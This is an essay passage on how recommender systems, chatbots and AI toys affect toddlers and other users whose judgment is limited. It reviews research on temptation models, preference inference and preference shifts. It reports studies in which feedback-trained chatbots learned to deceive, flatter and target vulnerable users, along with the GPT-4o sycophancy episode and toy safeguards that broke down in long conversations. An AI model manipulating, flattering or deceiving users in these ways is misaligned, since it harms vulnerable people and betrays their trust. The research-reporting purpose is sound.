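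This version still assumes that a child will sit through a worthwhile video that has no immediate appeal, which few toddlers would do. A stricter version removes System 2, and the child stops watching as soon as an item fails to appeal. The session then lasts 1/(1 − *p*) items on average, and the net utility is *v*/(1 − *pq*) − *W*/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.8 the child watches five items on average and loses 0.83, and at *p* = 0.9 the child watches ten and loses 4.64. These losses are smaller than in the previous version, but they begin at the same value, *p* = 0.71.

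When a toddler is handed a tablet, System 2 never has an opportunity to refuse. The original paper comes closest to this case in a remark about embedded media, such as a clip that a friend posts on another site, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat as use that System 2 had no opportunity to refuse. Later models also rely on refusal. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) has System 2 decide whether to engage with each recommendation and System 1 determine for how long, so users with enough foresight can deliberately steer the algorithm.

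### The caregiver's view

For a toddler, a caregiver has the power to refuse. To use it as the foresighted adult does, the caregiver would have to know the child's net utility, but may see only that the child is quiet. The child is probably at least as quiet at *p* = 0.9 as at *p* = 0.2, and stays quiet for longer, which gives the caregiver time to cook or work. Someone who judges an app by how well it calms the child will therefore like it more as *p* rises, which is the opposite of how the foresighted adult responds. Even a careful parent can make this mistake, because the harm in the model is the play, talk or sleep that the child missed, and nobody can see that by looking at the child.

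Caregivers do see some signs, such as a tantrum when the screen goes off or a disturbing video in the viewing history, but a fixed limit works even without them. In the stricter version of the model, if every video is irresistible (*p* = 1), a child who always stops after two items gains 0.7, the best possible result. Stopping after five gains only 0.04, and stopping after six loses 0.47. Real caregivers can't calculate the best limit because they don't know *v* or *q*, but almost any limit prevents the worst losses in the table.

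Because toddlers don't leave, the platform also loses a warning sign. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking the number of users as well as the length of their sessions. If moreishness is rising, people with better things to do will leave, while those who remain will watch for longer. Among toddlers, the number of users won't fall even when moreishness rises.

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) object that real people do more than either use a platform or quit it, and propose looking at how often they return. In their model, a session that only left the user wanting more makes a return more likely for a short time, while a useful session does so for much longer. A platform could therefore estimate usefulness from the timing of visits. They show that this works on synthetic data, but they leave out long-term addiction. They also assume that long-term returns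 are more likely to be conscious decisions. For a two-year-old, the decision is largely the caregiver's, so the timing of visits may reflect when the caregiver is busy, such as when cooking dinner.

### Autoplay, thumbnails and breaks

An app's design also affects *p*. Autoplay raises it because the next video starts before System 2 can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this can help a platform measure moreishness. If turning on autoplay increases the time spent watching celebrity gossip much more than the time spent watching science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Viewers don't have to answer any questions for this test, so it would work for toddlers too.

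Thumbnails have a similar effect. In an extended version of the model, viewers choose from several previews and immediately take any that appeals to System 1. If each preview has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% with five previews and 93% with twelve. Adults also benefit from a longer list, since it gives System 2 a better choice when it is in control. In one of the paper's examples, adults with more options even watch less and gain more, because they become choosier about staying. A toddler without a System 2 doesn't get these benefits, so more previews only add temptation.

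Breaks should lower *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with little appeal and little value that leaves the viewer's interest in further videos intact, and they show that mixing items averages their *p*, *q* and *v*. Suppose one item in ten is a break with no appeal and no value. For the toddler at *p* = 0.9, the session falls from 14 items to 9.8 and the loss from 6.5 to 2.3. At *p* = 0.2, the same breaks reduce the viewer's gain from 2.25 to 1.7.

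A field experiment on a major short-video platform suggests that this may not work so neatly. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign that promoted celebrity-recorded sleep reminders to cut late-night use. Both late-night and overall use rose instead, although the campaign changed the ranking of only about 0.25% of the videos recommended to each user per day. The proposed explanation is that the reminders disrupted the recommender's settled pattern of recommendations, and it then found videos that matched users better. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues cannot produce this result because its recommender does not learn from the break. The reminders were also a weak sort of break, since they were themselves celebrity videos, and an app that simply stopped might do better.

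### Whose preferences are the true ones?

On a conference poster about the model, Kleinberg and colleagues describe System 2 as "the agent's true preferences". They assume this and do not test it. People who plan to watch a documentary and end up enjoying a silly comedy may have been wrong about what they wanted when they made the plan.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists for picturing a perfectly rational person trapped inside a psychological shell, and argue that the psychology of two systems doesn't support this picture. Reflective thinking evolved later than impulse and may mostly serve to handle problems that impulse handles badly, so there is no reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own. For example, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front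 of the counter might have no settled preference between them, even with unlimited self-control and reasoning power. Similarly, there may be no fact about exactly how many videos an adult really wanted to watch.

The objection weakens the model for adults but does not refute it. Infante and colleagues accept that two-part models may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. People who keep deleting and reinstalling the same app are in a similar position.

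The problem is worse for a two-year-old, who may have no reflective preferences for System 2 to represent. Infante and colleagues discuss a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate for the sake of a balanced diet. The parent is looking after the child's welfare, but the child's wish for chocolate "is not a mistake", because the pleasure is real and the wish makes sense given every reason the child can understand. A toddler who wants another video is in the same situation, with no reflective preference for someone to take the tablet away.

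Philosophers disagree about when children become capable of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood*, they typically doubt that children under ten have any capacity for it. Some think that young children do not care about anything in a stable way, and others point to a lack of experience or of critical reflection. The philosopher Amy Mullin sets a lower bar, requiring some control of impulses, some stable attachments, and confidence in being able to reach at least some goals, but not much self-examination. A four-year-old who turns down a cartoon to finish a drawing for Grandma would seem to meet it at that moment. The concept of System 2 may therefore apply to many four-year-olds some of the time, but very little to most two-year-olds.

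For a toddler, then, *v* has to measure welfare as someone else judges it, and the answer can depend on what that person counts. In the model, enjoyment adds nothing to utility once System 2 has had enough. Suppose a toddler's enjoyment of each extra video is worth 0.4. The four extra videos at *p* = 0.8 then each lower utility by 0.6 instead of 1, and the net utility changes from −1.5 to +0.1. Anyone who uses the model to show that a child is worse off has to defend the value they put on the child's enjoyment.

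Whether more watching leaves the child worse off also depends on what the child would otherwise be doing. If the alternative is a dull waiting room, with *W* = 0.5, the same videos at *p* = 0.8 leave the child 3 better off. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) centers its model on this point. It gives each item two scores, enrichment for its real value to the user and temptation for its immediate pull, and takes no position on inner selves. If the user's alternative is better than anything on the platform, as for a student avoiding exam preparation, the best recommendation is something untempting or nothing at all.

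This model suits small children better than one with a System 2, because enrichment can mean long-term benefit. But a platform has to estimate the two scores from data, and Anwar and colleagues estimate them by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. They assume ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do. Two-year-olds give no ratings, and a four-year-old's "I like it" mostly reflects enjoyment, so the comparison would reveal little about enrichment.

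## Can a system learn a young child's interests from the child's behavior?

Two-year-olds don't rate videos, but a video site can record what they tap, how long they watch and when they stop, and a camera could record where they look. Engineers might hope that enough of this data would reveal what is good for a child without anyone having to ask.

Behavior depends both on what a person wants and on how well the person pursues it. A toddler who watches a surprise-egg video to the end may love it or may be unable to look away, and the viewing record is the same in both cases.

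### Two explanations of one viewing record

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the general form of this problem. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The planner, *p*, turns those scores into behavior and includes all the person's skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the behavior, π, and must find a planner and a reward function that together produce it, so that *p*(*R*) = π.

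Suppose a site plays ten surprise-egg videos in a row, and a toddler watches all ten to the end. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | Score for watching | Score for stopping | How the child acts on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves it | 1 | 0 | Does whatever scores highest |
| Cannot look away | 0 | 1 | Ignores the scores and watches whatever moves |
| Does not care | 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores and watches whatever moves |
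| Gets everything backwards | 0 | 1 | Does whatever scores lowest |

The last explanation is absurd, but the first two are believable and call for opposite responses. A helpful system would play an eleventh video if the child loves them, but stop if the child cannot look away.

Observing the child watch ten more videos, or designing a cleverer test, would not show whether the child likes the videos or cannot look away. Researchers could put a wind-up toy beside the screen and find that the child turns to whichever moves more. That seems to suggest that the child cannot look away, but a child who loves movement would do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, any reward function (a set of scores for how much the person values each outcome) would still fit. This is because, for any behavior, there is a possible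 planner, or way of turning scores into actions, that produces it whatever the scores are.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. Some of the shortest explanations are useless, such as one in which the person wants to do exactly what they do and so never makes a mistake. Reversing both the scores and the planner also adds very little length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a child wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the correct explanation is probably longer than the useless ones, because it has to specify every bias and how strong it is.

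The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but a designer can build them in. A few would rule out the bottom row of the table. Toddlers are a hard case because two sensible explanations of their behavior remain after the silly ones are eliminated, and adults who know a child well may disagree about which is right.

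Software that infers people's goals needs a model of how people plan, too. *MindZero* (2026) bases its approach on Bayesian inverse planning, in which the software simulates how someone with a possible goal would plan and compares the result with what the person did. The inference can only be as accurate as the simulated planning. If the simulation assumes that people can almost always stop when they want to, the software would infer that a toddler who watched ten videos wanted to watch all ten, even if the toddler had wanted to stop sooner.

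### Predicting behavior and inverting it

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in terms of psychology, comparing behavioral data to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long sound takes to return, and the crew can convert this time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. Inferring a mental state from behavior is a similar inversion, and it requires a theory of how the mental state produced the behavior. Engineers often just predict watch time because doing so seems to require no such theory.

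Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what to order from what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so has been buying only small bags. The pantry detects that the Doritos always run out and orders bigger bags. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat. More data would improve its predictions, but the owner would eat even more Doritos.

In an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, the algorithm that ranks friends' posts placed posts by friends of another race or religion lower, even after the auditors accounted for how interested users were in the content. When asked, the same users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. People choose new friends more deliberately, and the algorithm that suggests them did not show this pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure increased the bias. The ranking algorithm had apparently picked up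 a bias from quick, automatic clicks that its users did not endorse. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms trained on behavior infer preferences incorrectly whenever psychological biases affect the choice.

Accurate prediction can hide this kind of failure. In *When Preference Is Not Enough*, Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026) tested eight recommendation algorithms on film ratings and anime viewing histories. The algorithms did reasonably well for under-18s on the usual measure, which is whether titles a user liked appear near the top of the list. But 32% to 48% of the titles they recommended to these users were rated for mature audiences. Some of this reflected what the young people already watched. However, 174 anime viewers under 18 had never watched a mature title, and one typical algorithm still gave them lists that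 were 26% R-rated.

Most of these users were teenagers, and an R rating is weak evidence that a film would harm a 16-year-old. The result matters here because the researchers could detect the problem only by using a standard from outside the viewing data.

A system needs a standard other than behavior even more for toddlers than for adults. Kleinberg and colleagues want to infer what adults would choose if they deliberated. A two-year-old may have no such preference, and even a perfect inference from behavior would reveal only what the child wants and enjoys, not how a video affects the child's sleep or vocabulary.

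### What users must do to steer the system

Adults can refuse what they don't want and let the algorithm learn from the refusals, even before engineers solve the inversion problem. Ali Shirali's *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* works out how much refusing this takes, using the split between System 1 and System 2 described earlier.

Suppose an algorithm maximizes viewing time, and a tempting clip holds a user for 10 minutes while a better one holds them for 4. If the user accepts everything, the algorithm will show the tempting clip. If the user always accepts the better clip but accepts the tempting one only with probability *f*, the tempting clip averages 10*f* minutes and the better one 4. The algorithm will then show the better clip only if 10*f* is less than 4, so the user must accept the tempting clip less than 40% of the time.

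Even this may not be enough. The algorithm at first has no information about which kind of user it is serving, and the tempting clip is better for some people. If such people are common, the algorithm starts everyone on the tempting clip. A user who prefers the other clip must then refuse the tempting one completely and get nothing until the recommendations change.

Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the user looks. Suppose the better clip is worth 5 to the user and the tempting one 4, and each clip counts for γ times as much as the one before it. Always accepting the tempting clip is worth 4 + 4γ + 4γ² + …, and refusing it once to get the better clip from then on is worth 0 + 5γ + 5γ² + …. Refusing is better only if 5γ > 4, or γ > 0.8. Shirali converts γ into an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of clips ahead that the user considers. In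 this example the horizon must be more than 5. If the tempting clip were worth only 1, the horizon would only have to be more than 1.25. Users with shorter horizons accept the tempting clip every time, so the algorithm never learns that they would rather have the better one.

Shirali has no data on children, but toddlers seem to meet none of the conditions. They would have to turn down the more tempting clip six times in ten, even though their inhibition is weak and autoplay starts the clip without any action from them. They would have to give up something enjoyable now to get better clips later. They would also have to know which clips are better for them, which the model assumes every user knows, and understand that refusing one video affects which one comes next.

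In the model, the algorithm can't distinguish a toddler who accepts everything from a child for whom the tempting clip is better, because both behave the same way. Users who accept everything also push the algorithm's starting point toward the tempting clip, which makes it harder for other users to steer the algorithm.

Shirali proposes a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest. Users who click can identify themselves while still accepting the tempting clip just under 40% of the time. If the click counts as a loss of 0.1 on the same scale, the horizon needed in the example falls from 5 clips to 3.5. That reduction is useful for an adult, but a toddler still has to look several clips ahead, refuse most of the tempting ones, and know what the button means. Small children press bright buttons for fun, and an algorithm can learn nothing from random presses.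 A parent could press the button instead, but then the system would be learning from a caregiver's rating, not the child's behavior.

### When the system shapes the child's tastes

Recommendations also change a child's tastes, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. A child who has watched two hundred surprise-egg videos may start asking for surprise eggs. If the system then plays more of these videos, it is satisfying a taste it helped create. Researchers call this kind of change a preference shift.

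*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied preference shifts in simulated users, whose tastes drifted toward whatever they expected the system to offer. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. One recommender maximized engagement at each step. Another was trained by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, to maximize long-term engagement. A third was trained like the second but also rewarded for recommending items that suited users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

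| Tastes used to score the recommendations | Step-by-step | Long-term | Long-term, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender engaged users most, so a company that measured only engagement would have chosen it. But its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial tastes. It had moved users toward the tastes that were easiest to serve. The correction prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by about 30%.

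Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation that rewards a recommender for manipulating users' tastes, and they point out that nobody had measured how much such manipulation happens in practice. It hasn't been measured in toddlers either. Their tastes clearly change with what they see, but no study described here separates a recommender's influence from that of siblings, toys and growing up.

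The correction would also need a different baseline for children. Initial tastes are a crude but understandable baseline for adults, but a three-year-old who still had the tastes of an 18-month-old would be a cause for concern. The tastes a child would have after a year of random videos are not a sensible baseline either.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine whether any baseline would be adequate. They model people whose reward functions change and whom an AI system can influence. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first one the system shows him scores −100 by his current preferences, but it changes those preferences so that each later one scores +100. A system that maximizes the total score over three or more steps will therefore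 turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement work essentially this way, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses the site its users' trust only later, so a system that plans less far ahead has more reason to show it.

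The 2024 paper compares eight standards for judging a system that can change people, and finds a serious flaw in each. Several of the flaws are easy to see with a small child:

- Judging by the child's initial preferences can lock them in, so the system keeps serving a two-year-old's tastes to a four-year-old.
- Judging by the child's final preferences gives the system every reason to produce a child who is easy to please.
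- Allowing only influence that every possible version of the child would accept often means doing nothing, since the version that loves surprise eggs objects to losing them.
- Judging by one "correct" set of preferences works if somebody chooses well, but the choice cannot come from the data.

Parents routinely use the last of these standards, for example when they offer vegetables to a child who hates them, hoping the child will come to like them. This has the same mathematical form as Bob's case, since the child objects at first and approves afterwards. Carroll and colleagues note that their own example can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on what the numbers represent. A recommender that gets a child to love picture books could produce the same data as one that gets a child to love unboxing videos.

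### What a baby's attention reveals

Behavior still carries some information about a child's interests, and the best evidence comes from babies. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes. Each box opened repeatedly, revealing either a toy or nothing. Some boxes never revealed a toy, some revealed one at every opening after the first, and others fell in between. Each animation stopped when the infant looked away for a full second, or after one minute.

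The researchers compared the infants with an ideal learner, a statistical model that starts by treating a toy and an empty box as equally likely and updates after every opening. If a toy has appeared four times in a row, the model's probability of another is 5/6. The surprise of an outcome, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so another toy would have a surprise of 0.26 bits and an empty box 2.58 bits.

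Infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when an event had about a 42% chance of happening (around 1.25 bits). A second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes on the screen, found the same U-shaped pattern. In the first experiment, an event one standard deviation from average complexity raised the chance of looking away by only about 5% (p = .049). In the second, the increase was about 43% in the analysis that accounted for the order of events.

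Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid wasting effort on what they already know or can't yet understand. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites similar findings in older children and gives the usual explanation that material of medium complexity is the easiest to learn from. If so, a child who loses interest in a counting song may have learned it, and one who turns away from a story may find it too hard. A recommender would be using engagement well if it responded by offering the first child something slightly harder and the second something slightly easier.

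The experiments support only part of this argument. Kidd and colleagues did not measure learning, and they leave open whether the infants' preference improves it. An event can also remain surprising after a child has nothing more to learn about it. For example, a toy that appears at random half the time always carries about one bit of surprise per opening, close to the level that held infants' attention best. Surprise-egg videos work similarly, because the format never changes and the toy inside is always a surprise. A system that kept toddlers at the level of surprise they prefer could hold their attention without teaching them anything.

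Kidd and colleagues also kept the displays neutral by randomizing the toys, colors and positions, so that only predictability could explain the results. Children's videos are far from neutral. In *Infant attention to rhythmic audiovisual synchrony is modulated by stimulus properties*, infants looked at the screen about 4% longer when the sound was low-pitched. *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* reports that looking time depended on the quantity of edges in a picture for older infants, but not for toddlers. These effects are modest and vary with age, but anyone using looking as a sign of learning must first account for them.

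### What would make the inference work

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing several kinds of behavior, because some are more automatic than others. An adult may click on an article without thinking, but probably decides more deliberately to comment on it. When the two kinds of behavior indicate different interests, the automatic one may be misleading.

A toddler's behavior also varies in this way. Asking for a video by name the next morning takes memory and some intention, as does leaving a favorite toy to fetch the tablet, whereas staying in front of a video that autoplay started takes no decision. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a child loves a video or merely can't look away. If the child would finish the video 95% of the time in either case, even a thousand finished viewings wouldn't change those odds. But if children who love a video ask for it the next day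 60% of the time, and children who merely can't look away ask 20% of the time, a single request raises the probability that the child loves it from 50% to 75%.

The 60% and 20% are invented. Real figures would have to come from studies of children, because a viewing log can't provide them. The child might also make the request in the kitchen, where the site doesn't record it. Even a toddler's most deliberate behavior is fairly impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a less biased measure is still biased, and that extrapolating beyond the available range of behavior requires a mathematical model of how impulse distorts choice. Psychologists have few models that precise for adults, let alone for two-year-olds.

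They also suggest collecting expensive data from a small group and using it to draw conclusions about everyone else. For adults, this means surveys that ask about their considered preferences. For toddlers, researchers could run the missing experiment described earlier, randomly varying what the recommender offers and measuring how the children fare. A model trained on the results could then estimate, from another child's viewing, how a change in recommendations would affect that child. This would not require working out what the toddler thinks or wants, and random assignment would keep the results from being skewed by the fact that restless children are given more screen time.

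Inferring a child's interests from a link between viewing and outcomes would still require assumptions. The link would have to hold for families outside the study, and researchers would need to check it separately at each age, because the same behavior can mean different things. For example, watching a song for the twentieth time might be practice at 18 months and habit at four years. Someone would also have to decide which outcomes count and how much weight to give enjoyment relative to them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

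More recently, some of the same researchers proposed using AI algorithms as "thought partners" that bring people closer to preferences they would endorse on reflection (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*). This requires a user who can reflect, so for a toddler, the algorithm would have to work with the parent instead.

A site could make some progress without any of this, because a partial inversion can still be useful. People click on the top search result partly because it is at the top, and search engines improved when engineers corrected for this, without understanding everything else in the searcher's mind. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend similar caution about temptation, so their smart pantry treats empty Doritos bags as ambiguous evidence. With small children, a video site could likewise give little or no weight to minutes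 that follow an autoplay start when nobody has touched the screen.

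## Does the same problem arise with chatbots and AI toys?

A video site can recommend only videos that already exist. A chatbot, or a toy with one inside, writes each reply for the person it is talking to. If engineers train it to increase some measure of use, it may therefore produce replies fitted to whatever the user has just revealed.

Chatbots and AI toys may also be optimized for approval instead of watch time. Approval is probably a better guide to welfare for an adult who wanted a recipe, because a thumbs-up takes a deliberate act, while watch time goes up even if a child does nothing. But people usually give their approval before they know how the advice will turn out, and they tend to approve of being agreed with.

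### Training on approval

When companies use reinforcement learning to improve a chatbot, a reward signal scores its replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores traditionally came from paid annotators' judgments, but users' reactions are a free and plentiful alternative.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so Meta built a second model to predict which replies would get one. It then trained three versions of the assistant, giving predicted hearts no weight, a little weight or more weight alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a little weight and by 28% with more.

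Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions. The assistant's tone became bubblier, and when the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, it kept ending its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictor also gave justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom send a heart after a refusal.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predict whether people keep using the assistant, so approval was partly a proxy for engagement. A ten-point rise in a new user's rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Han and colleagues also list continuing the conversation and coming back the next day as possible signals, and a child too young to press a heart can provide both.

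### Singling out the users who are easily influenced

A chatbot trained on approval might treat most people well and a few people badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They used 128,000 opening prompts across four kinds of conversation.

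| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | To lie that it had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
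| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Every simulated user in these runs rewarded it, which is unrealistic. For the therapy-like conversations, the researchers therefore made most users reward good advice. They gave the minority who still rewarded bad advice backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

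An example with invented numbers shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 30% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 20% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. A model that is honest with everyone gets approval 78.8% of the time, and one that encourages everyone gets it 31.2% of the time. A model that can tell the groups apart, and encourages only the 2%, gets approval 80.2% of the time. That is a gain of only 1.4 percentage points over honesty with everyone, but nothing in the ratings offsets it.

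Safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even until they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce harm in therapy-like conversations, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the lying, but the resulting model steered people away from booking at all, which is harder to notice. The model that targeted 2% of its users scored no worse than the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

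These experiments show that targeting can happen but don't measure how often it does. Williams and colleagues built the weaknesses into their simulated users and tested no real ones. The conversations lasted only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. But the researchers found similar harm with larger models, and they expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

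The simulated users did not include children, but a four-year-old's age is much easier to detect from speech than a user's gullibility is from a typed message. If a company trained a chatbot to keep users talking, and small children kept talking for different reasons than adults do, the model could learn to treat the children differently even if they were a very small share of its users.

### What the laboratories have found since

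A real example came in April 2025, when an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to flatter people, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

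Before the launch, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the version based on the users' response. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when users' ratings are good. This flattery was obvious enough for the company to notice within days, but a model that flattered only one user in fifty would be much harder to catch.

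Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published evidence from real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million of them for any that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. That is well below the 2% in the simulation, but Williams and colleagues saw little sign that targeting faded as the vulnerable group got smaller.

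Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because they could rarely see what people did next. They also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to a chatbot. Still, if users especially like the most worrying conversations, a company that trains on user approval will reward some of the replies it should try to prevent.

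Many AI toys are marketed as warm, but training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, even when the training doesn't use users' ratings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points, and by about 11 points when the user had stated a belief.

### AI toys for under-fives

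Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson ran what their university calls the first systematic study of how conversational AI toys may influence development up to age five. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, they filmed 14 children at London children's centers playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio Interactive. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. They also surveyed early-years staff and held discussions with staff and 19 leaders of children's charities.

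Gabbo was bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It also responded poorly to feelings. When a five-year-old said "I love you" to it, it answered with a "friendly reminder" to follow its guidelines. It misheard a three-year-old who said "I'm sad" and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." It also mistook parents' voices for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to listen.

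These failures come from incompetence and are almost the opposite of flattery. A toy trained to win approval would presumably have told the five-year-old that it loved them too. Manufacturers have good reason to fix these failures, but a more skillful toy could be a bigger worry. Goodacre worries that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling a grown-up. Gabbo gives them little reason to come back for comfort, but a toy that soothed them well might compete with a parent. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sesame Workshop, the maker of *Sesame Street*, has ruled out an AI-powered Elmo for this reason.

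The children's approval would also be a poor measure of the toy's behavior, since they hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it despite its replies. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, a 2026 paper, describes another study in which children thought of toys that simulated emotion and memory as social beings, even when the toys didn't respond as expected. Small children also love teddy bears that can't talk. If a company counted "I love you" as a good rating, it would be measuring the child's imagination as much as the toy's behavior.

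None of this shows that toy makers train their models on children's reactions. R.J. Cross of the consumer group U.S. PIRG told Giella that the toys run on general-purpose models designed for adults, so anything those models learned about pleasing people probably came mostly from adults. Some makers do design for engagement in simpler ways. In its 2026 tests, PIRG found toys with game-like features to keep children coming back. It also found that one robot, the Miko 3, had become "much less clingy" and that its chatbot can now be switched off, so makers can evidently do less to hold children's attention when they choose to.

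Safeguards can also fail as a conversation gets longer. In 2025, PIRG's testers found that the safeguards in a teddy bear called Kumma held at first but broke down as the conversation went on, until the bear was explaining how to light a match. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) recounts that the company withdrew the bear and audited it. A short test would have missed the problem, and small children are likely to have long conversations.

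The Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group found "no convincing evidence" on the impacts or safety of AI chatbots or AI toys for under-fives, and advised parents not to let young children use them until more is known. Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, agrees that researchers know very little, but argues that banning sales would keep it that way. That is a fair objection to a ban without any research, because fourteen filmed play sessions can show how a toy responds, but not how months of living with it affect a child's speech or friendships. Researchers could still follow a few hundred volunteer families without shops selling the toys to everyone else, so the group's caution doesn't have to stop them from learning more.

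### Adults whose judgment is impaired

Some adults, like small children, have trouble judging their own interests, but only at certain times or about certain things. A person in a manic episode may be certain for a week about a plan they would normally reject. Someone with dementia may judge well in the morning and badly in the evening, or know which music they like but not whether a stranger is cheating them.

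Approval from users with delusions or dementia is also weak evidence that a chatbot is good for them. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for chatbots that serve people's well-being, discusses reports of "delusional spirals" in which users voiced fear or uncertainty while the chatbot kept affirming their strange beliefs. A system trained on ratings would learn from that fear or uncertainty only if it led to a thumbs-down. People with dementia may have forgotten a conversation by the time its consequences appear, and then they can't report regretting it.

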